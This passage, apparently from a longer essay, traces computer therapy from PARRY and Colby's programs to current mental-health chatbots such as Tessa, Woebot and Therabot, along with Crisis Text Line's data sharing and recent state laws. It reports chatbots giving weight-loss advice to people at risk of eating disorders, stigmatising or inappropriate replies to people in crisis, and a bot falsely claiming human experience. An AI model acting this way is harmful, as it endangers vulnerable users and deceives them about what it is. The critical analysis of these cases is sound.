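The program then chose a reply from lists of prewritten sentences, according to the kind of remark, the topics already discussed and the three levels. After an insult, with anger high and the other levels moderate, it picked from a list of counter-attacks such as "Do you know what you are doing?" If it recognized nothing, it could ask what the interviewer meant or change the subject. A strong version simulated delusions about the Mafia, and its levels rose sharply, while a weak version simulated only suspicion. Both started afresh with each interview.

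This gave PARRY a state that carried over from one reply to the next, which DOCTOR lacked, and made it touchier as an interview went badly. It also made the program's misunderstandings plausible, much as the therapist's role had done for ELIZA, though not always. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, report that dozens of clinicians tried early versions and three diagnosed brain damage. PARRY had failed to follow what they typed, and its irrelevant answers looked like inattention.

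For the formal test in that paper, psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype and rated how paranoid each one was. Nobody told the psychiatrists that a computer was involved. Based on the ratings, Colby and colleagues considered PARRY's resemblance to the patients satisfactory. There were only four patients, all from one locked ward, and one took part four times. One of the researchers also corrected the spelling in the interviewers' messages before they reached the program, a help the human patients didn't get.

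Colby and Hilf then asked the harder question of whether experts could tell which of two patients was a program when they knew that one was. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed one human patient and PARRY. In the two transcripts printed in the paper, the human patient believes that the Hell's Angels have a contract out on his life, while PARRY's replies express worry about crooked gambling at a racetrack. Colby and Hilf mailed transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and 100 members of a computing society.

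| Judges | Replies | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychiatrists | 41 | 21 (51%) | 20 |
| Computer scientists | 67 | 32 (48%) | 35 |

Both groups did about as well as chance. But the conclusion that experts "could not distinguish" the program from a patient is a little too strong. With 41 replies, the researchers' own margin of error is wide enough that as many as two-thirds of psychiatrists could have chosen correctly. The judges also worked from transcripts and couldn't ask their own questions. Colby and Hilf acknowledge that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

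Within those limits, the test shows that PARRY's typed answers resembled a paranoid patient's in a short first interview. It doesn't show that the theory behind the program is correct, since a wrong theory might produce the same sentences. Colby and colleagues had made that distinction a year earlier. The test also provides no evidence about treatment, because PARRY gave no therapy and the real patients were there for comparison, so nobody measured whether anyone felt better. *Human-Computer Conversation*, a later survey, ranks PARRY as almost certainly the best conversation program overall, but that ranking is about conversation, not therapy.

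PARRY also had a conversation with DOCTOR, which Cerf (1973) published "for your entertainment" as *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*, in a series of technical memos for people building computer networks. DOCTOR opened by greeting PARRY and asking about its problems. The session took place on 18 September 1972 and the memo is dated 21 January 1973, which is probably why some sources date the conversation to 1972 and others to 1973. The session involved neither a patient nor a therapist, so it can't count as an early success of computer therapy.

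Zeavin's view of PARRY is hard to establish. She told Williams that her chapter on auto-intimacy deals with "AI agents", which could include PARRY, but Carr's account of that history is about ELIZA, SHRINK and Overcoming Depression. PARRY would in any case be a poor fit for auto-intimacy, because a psychiatrist who questions a simulated patient is examining the program, not using it to relate to himself.

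### Overcoming Depression and the cognitive turn

Colby, by then at UCLA, returned to treatment with a program called Overcoming Depression. Carr quotes its promise to make patients "experts in their own depression". *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, a trial of a later program, describes it as combining written information about depression with a simulated dialogue between therapist and patient. Carr dates the release to 1991, while the trial paper dates it to 1990.

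The new program used cognitive therapy, which teaches patients to notice and correct the distorted thoughts that keep them depressed. According to Carr's summary, Zeavin links programs like this, meant to "reprogram" patients' thoughts and behaviour, to the rise of cognitive science in the 1970s. On this account, cognitive science displaced psychoanalysis because it was compatible with a new and lucrative world of computing.

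Colby's career fits the direction of Zeavin's account better than its timing. He trained in psychoanalysis and published *A Skeptical Psychoanalyst* in 1958. At a conference in 1962 he described beliefs as "the molecular units of information processing" and the psychoanalytic term "complex" as a list of related beliefs. Slater, who quotes this, says Colby turned to computers because he doubted that psychoanalysis worked. He was therefore describing the mind in terms of information well before the 1970s. SHRINK came before the change that is supposed to explain such programs, so Zeavin's account fits Overcoming Depression much better.

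Cognitive therapy suits software because its lessons come in a set order, with exercises such as recording a thought and finding a more rational alternative. A program can present those without understanding the patient's life story. But cognitive therapy's success may have other causes too. *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression* points out that many controlled studies had tested it with human therapists, so a health system that wanted evidence had reason to prefer it with or without computers.

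The evidence for Colby's own program was poor. The same paper cites a small controlled study in which using it did not improve the outcomes of depressed hospital inpatients. This is the most direct test of his ideas about treatment, but inpatients are probably more severely ill than the people at home for whom he designed the program, and a small study can miss a modest benefit.

Other programs did better. One from the 1980s, also entirely text, matched standard cognitive therapy in a randomized trial for mild to moderate depression. A later trial assigned 45 outpatients, in groups of 15, to standard cognitive therapy, shorter sessions combined with a multimedia program, or a waiting list. Both treated groups improved about equally, and much more than the waiting list. The program reduced the therapist's time over nine sessions from 450 minutes to 250. A therapist was still needed but could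 treat more people, which is close to what Colby and his co-authors had promised in 1966, though short of a computer handling hundreds of patients an hour.

Colby was still interested in automating psychotherapy in 1999, when he described himself in *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program* as a psychiatrist who wanted computer programs "to conduct psychotherapy" and quoted Socrates on curing the soul with fair words. By then he had lost his federal support. Carr writes that the National Institute of Mental Health stopped funding Overcoming Depression after a few years because turning a prototype into something that could plausibly replace a clinician had proved too daunting.

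Colby thought the institute was too conservative. He predicted that the money would come from the private sector once it realized "how much money can be made from conversing computers". Carr says he was right, and cites the $1.5 billion that investors put into mental health start-ups in 2020. Private money did come, but many of the companies she has in mind sold quick prescriptions or sessions with human therapists, so investors in 2020 were not yet mainly funding conversing computers.

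## What the history says about today's therapy chatbots

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced that it was closing its helpline and promoted a chatbot called Tessa. Within weeks it withdrew Tessa for giving dieting advice. Zeavin discussed the case that June on *Beware The Robo-Therapist* (2023), an episode of a podcast in which the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna criticise inflated claims about AI. She argued mostly from the history of hotlines, and nobody in the conversation mentioned ELIZA.

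Zeavin argues that because more people need care than therapists can see, institutions look for ways to treat them in bulk. She said that volunteers and bots have been the two ways to "batch process patients" since the middle of the twentieth century. Both are cheap or free, and they mostly serve people who can't afford a therapist. A bot seems even safer to confide in than an anonymous volunteer because no human is there to judge, but its owner can store and reuse whatever people type. In what Zeavin called a "choosing of the lower standard", bot makers tend to answer only to data ethics, which covers matters such as consent and privacy, and not to the stricter ethics of psychology and psychiatry.

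Zeavin defends hotline volunteers, and said she had trained in person for four months before she could answer calls on a rape crisis line. She doesn't object to cheap care as such, so her case against bots has to rest on who gets them, what happens to the data and who is responsible when they fail.

### Tessa, Koko and Crisis Text Line

NEDA's helpline had six paid staff, a couple of supervisors and up to 200 volunteers. Demand rose during the pandemic, and the overworked staff voted to unionise. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) quotes an email of 31 March in which NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, which meant Tessa. She later said that people had conflated two separate decisions, closing the helpline and offering Tessa, but this is hard to reconcile with her email.

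The motive is less clear. Hanna called the closure retaliation against the union. Fortune (2023) reported that NEDA denied any connection and blamed growing legal liability and long waits, while former workers called the move anti-union. Zeavin's argument depends only on a bot having replaced people, not on the motive.

Sharon Maxwell, an activist in recovery from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and got advice on losing weight, including counting calories. This was puzzling because the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her team had designed Tessa to choose from prewritten replies. On the podcast, Bender suspected that someone had since added a language model, and Zeavin said she didn't know. Bender was right. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, the company that ran Tessa, told NPR that a 2022 upgrade had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. He said NEDA's contract covered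 the change, but Thompson said Cass had never told NEDA about it.

Generative AI may not explain everything that went wrong. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity had complained that Tessa was steering her towards "healthy" snacks. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied her team had written it. The psychologists, NEDA and the company each had a different account of what was in the program, and NEDA learned of the worst replies from Maxwell's screenshots. This is better evidence for Zeavin's point about responsibility than for any general claim about language models.

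She was less accurate about Koko, an online service where people ask each other for emotional support. Zeavin said it had swapped its volunteers for ChatGPT without telling users, and Bender corrected her during the recording. According to Gizmodo, the experiment used GPT-3, an older model, to draft replies that human helpers could edit, send or reject. Koko therefore combined Zeavin's two cheap options, volunteers and AI, instead of replacing one with the other.

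Accounts differ on whether the people asking Koko for help knew that a bot had helped write the replies. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, told Gizmodo Australia that a label on each message disclosed the bot's role. But New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* quotes his earlier posts, in which he said that people rated the AI-assisted messages higher than purely human ones, but that it stopped working "once people learned" a machine had helped. That suggests some people didn't know at first. He concluded that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty". Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy with it, so knowing doesn't always spoil the experience. It may matter more to people who expected a human.

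Crisis Text Line, which offers counselling by text message, is the strongest of the three cases for Zeavin's claim about data. Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, reports, citing public records, that in January 2018 the charity licensed its de-identified conversations to Loris.ai, a new for-profit company. According to Zeavin, one person ran both organisations for a time. She said the data went into customer service bots, but the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* describes software that helped human agents judge a customer's mood. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement on 31 January 2022, after Politico reported on it, and said Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

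The case doesn't support Zeavin's stronger claim that these systems "de-anonymize" people in distress, since the charity said it had removed all identifying details. The privacy group EPIC (2022) made the more defensible objection that commercial use of such conversations is unethical however thoroughly they are anonymized.

The two kinds of ethics differ most clearly on consent. Crisis Text Line sent its terms automatically in reply to every first message, and said that all texters consented to them. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, granted that this might be legal consent but doubted that it was meaningful. A clinician would have to ask whether someone in crisis can agree to such terms at all. But Crisis Text Line's counsellors were human volunteers. The danger came from storing the conversations, and would apply to any service that keeps transcripts, with or without a bot.

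### Patients who are called users

Zeavin complained to Friedman in 2021 that mental health apps call the patient a "user" or, perhaps worse, a "consumer". She thought words such as "wellness", "companionship" and "coaching" were chosen to avoid the word "therapy". Nobody regulates these services as therapy, whatever good or harm they do.

Ross O'Brien ran the British business of Wysa, a chatbot with a penguin avatar and prewritten clinical replies. When Kleeman interviewed him for *Does AI know you better than you know yourself?* (2023), he hastily corrected himself whenever he said "patients", explaining that "we are not licensed to treat people". Şerife Tekin, a philosopher of psychiatry, told Kleeman that such wording helps companies escape the scrutiny that clinicians face. O'Brien's correction was also honest, because calling Wysa's users patients would imply a licence that it doesn't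 have. Such wording becomes a problem when a company offers help with depression and then uses it to disclaim responsibility for the results.

Some American states have begun to regulate therapy chatbots. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and barred therapists from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations. Nevada barred companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. Utah's rules are milder. They require mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restrict the sale of what users tell them.

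These laws address part of Zeavin's complaint. But Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so companies still have a reason to avoid the word "therapy". Rules for products sold as therapy also don't easily cover general-purpose chatbots, which many people use for therapy.

### Who uses chatbots for support

A poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that 16% of US adults, and 28% of those under 30, had used AI chatbots for mental health information in the past year. Fortune's *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026), which reports the poll, also cites research finding that about one in eight people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for their mental health. According to an OpenAI figure cited by Eck (2026) in *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?*, more than a million ChatGPT users each week have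 conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Zeavin's claim that poorer people get the substitute has some support. *Your New Therapist*, from KFF Health News, reports that uninsured adults in the KFF poll were about twice as likely as insured ones to say they used AI tools. Companies and aid workers have also brought chatbots to people with few alternatives. *The Therapist in the Machine* (McAllen, 2024) reports that the company behind Woebot, a scripted chatbot, made a deal to reach part-time workers whose jobs gave them no health benefits. Tekin, who gives the example of Karim, a chatbot for Syrian refugees in Lebanon from the company that later became Cass, said that the least the world owed the refugees was attention.

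But age matters too, and young people have reasons other than money to prefer a chatbot. Nearly 60% of the adults who had used one for mental health didn't follow up with a professional. That figure could include people who were discouraged from seeking care, people who couldn't get it and people who only wanted to talk through a bad week.

### What the studies measured

Colby never showed that SHRINK helped anyone. The makers of Therabot, a Dartmouth chatbot that runs on a language model, have a much better claim to have shown that theirs does. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Therabot as the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial.

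When Nicholas Jacobson and his team trained an early version of their chatbot on self-help forums, it produced the sentence "I want my life to be over", as he told The Daily Beast in 2022 for *The Strange, Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot*. A version trained on psychotherapy transcripts was quick to blame people's parents. The team then switched to training examples based on evidence-based treatments.

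Michael Heinz, Jacobson and their colleagues published the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

| Group using Therabot | Average fall in symptoms |
| --- | --- |
| Depression | 51% |
| Generalised anxiety | 31% |
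| At risk of an eating disorder | 19% |

These percentages overstate Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list improved too. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6 points on a 27-point scale among Therabot's users and by about 2.6 points among those waiting. The difference is still large enough to matter. Therabot also helped people at risk of eating disorders, the group that Tessa put in danger. But staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed unsafe or Therabot gave a bad answer, which nobody does for people using ChatGPT.

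Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is also a weak test. Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had found that people who used the original, scripted Tessa did better than people on a waiting list. A more demanding study compared Woebot with a journaling app, reading material about depression and ELIZA itself, and McAllen reports that Woebot did no better than these. One of the researchers, Todd Essig, is a critic of distance therapy.

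If a program from the 1960s can match a modern therapy app, some of the benefit may come from putting troubles into words, as in a diary. That would fit Zeavin's idea of auto-intimacy. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of Therabot, because Woebot was scripted and Therabot isn't. We would learn more from a trial comparing Therabot with ELIZA or a diary than from another trial comparing it with a waiting list.

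Judging safety requires different evidence, because an average improvement can hide a few disastrous conversations. In 2025 Jared Moore, Stevie Chancellor and their colleagues published *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They drew up standards from therapists' guidelines, then gave language models short descriptions of people with conditions such as schizophrenia, alcohol dependence and depression. They asked, for instance, whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%. Larger and newer models did no better than smaller and older ones.

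The researchers also tested replies to messages that suggested delusions, suicidal thoughts or other serious symptoms. Licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time and commercial therapy bots less than 60%. Chancellor discussed the results with Alix Dunn on the podcast *Computer Says Maybe*. According to the podcast's summary, the bots made for therapy did even worse than general models.

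That seems to contradict Heinz, who says Therabot differs from general models because it is "purpose-built", according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. The most likely explanation is that buyers can learn very little about a chatbot from the label "therapy". Dartmouth's team spent years developing Therabot and tested it on patients, but a company can give a general model a therapist's name and start selling it.

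The stigma study tested models that companies have since replaced, and its questions about stigma were very different from a real session, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current models. More recent tests that Fortune described in May 2026 suggest partial improvement. The models were generally good at recognising direct threats of suicide, but less reliable when the risk was indirect, for example in remarks about dieting or in beliefs that grew more extreme during a conversation. A scripted program usually can't follow indirect signs of risk at all, but a program that can keep a conversation going for hours has far more opportunity to miss them.

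### What carries over from the 1960s

The shortage argument has hardly changed. Colby offered his program to hospitals with too few therapists, and Heinz's team began Therabot to reduce disparities in access to care. Colby's prediction of commercial interest has also come true. The Daily Beast reported an estimated $123.5 million in total investment in Woebot.

People also still become attached to chatbots, though this attachment isn't necessarily the delusion Weizenbaum feared. Livia Garofalo and Briana Vecchione, writing for Data & Society, asked people when they turned to chatbots and kept hearing "When I'm alone". Many began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real, but they still felt relief. Some would have preferred a friend or a professional but felt they couldn't reach one.

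Garofalo and Vecchione use Zeavin's term auto-intimacy for this. They warn that users like being in control of the conversation, but a chatbot that follows their lead can become an echo, "therapeutic in form, but solipsistic in effect". Zeavin told McAllen something similar about AI bots in 2024: "mostly they reframe our content, giving it back to us", which keeps people chatting. Her description also fits DOCTOR, which built its replies from the user's own sentences. The comparison with ELIZA in McAllen's essay is McAllen's own, but Zeavin connects ELIZA to later programs in *The Distance Cure*, where she treats them as one history of auto-intimacy.

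"Reframing" leaves out too much to describe current chatbots, which can do more than reflect what users say. Tessa's weight-loss plan was harmful because it contained specific instructions that Maxwell hadn't supplied. DOCTOR couldn't have given such instructions because it contained no information about food. The same fluency that lets Therabot teach a useful technique lets another program give dangerous advice.

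A fluent program can also claim to have lived a human life. *No license required*, a consumer report by Hengesbach and Winters (2026), prints chatbot lines on its cover, including "I've lived pieces of this too". DOCTOR left its users to imagine a life behind the words, whereas this chatbot therapist claims the human life that Weizenbaum said a computer lacks.

Today's chatbots also differ from DOCTOR in memory and scale. DOCTOR kept a short queue of remarks from the current conversation, but Wysa can remember the name of a user's dog and ask about its walks. Weizenbaum worried about how very short exposures affected people at one laboratory. There is no case from the 1960s of someone returning to the same program every night for a year, so we can't learn from that period how such use affects people. The early cases do show that attachment can begin quickly and doesn't require a very good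 program.

### Access, and what it replaces

The argument for access is stronger now than when Colby made it, because Therabot's trial provides some evidence for it. The Daily Beast reports that the United States has enough specialists to meet the needs of only 28% of its population. McAllen reports that a clinical psychologist in New York can charge $275 to $475 an hour. Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that only 40% of people who do find treatment receive "minimally acceptable care".

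For someone with no therapist, the alternative to a chatbot is no treatment, and Therabot did better than that. Chatbots are also available at four in the morning, and some people tell them things they would be ashamed to tell a human. Withholding a treatment that works because a better one exists would hurt the poor first, since the rich already have the better one. Jacobson makes a modest version of this case. He doesn't think chatbots will ever replace clinicians, and asks only whether they are better than nothing.

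Zeavin answered this before Therabot's trial. She told Friedman that she wanted to complicate the word "access", because a supposedly democratizing process can push "less good care" onto already vulnerable communities. Tekin similarly fears a two-tier system. Jacobson himself concedes that people who can pay still get better care.

This objection isn't decisive if the second tier would otherwise have nothing, but it is much stronger if the chatbot changes what other help is available, as happened at NEDA. As Bender pointed out on the podcast, the studies of Tessa compared it with a waiting list, but callers to the helpline had been talking to people. A waiting-list trial is the right evidence for someone who can't find care, but not for an institution deciding whether to close an existing service.

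One charity's decision doesn't show that this will be common. In England, NHS services used Wysa to help people fill in forms and to give them exercises straight away, which needn't take a therapist away from anyone. Zeavin's alternative has drawbacks too. NEDA's helpline was failing its own staff before Tessa arrived, and training volunteers takes time and money. In *Therapy With a Human Face*, published in Dissent, Zeavin argues that therapy became devalued and out of reach partly as it became women's work. If she is right, paying for more human care would mean reversing a long decline in how much people value it, which a ban on chatbots wouldn't do.

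Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at Berkeley, told NPR that chatbots can help if they keep to evidence-based methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy, follow strict ethical limits and coordinate with a real therapist (WBHM, *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health*). Her proposal resembles the earlier trial in which a computer program cut therapists' hours without making patients worse off. It would meet most of Zeavin's objections, because a clinician would remain responsible for the patient. But it would do little for people who use a chatbot because they have no therapist.
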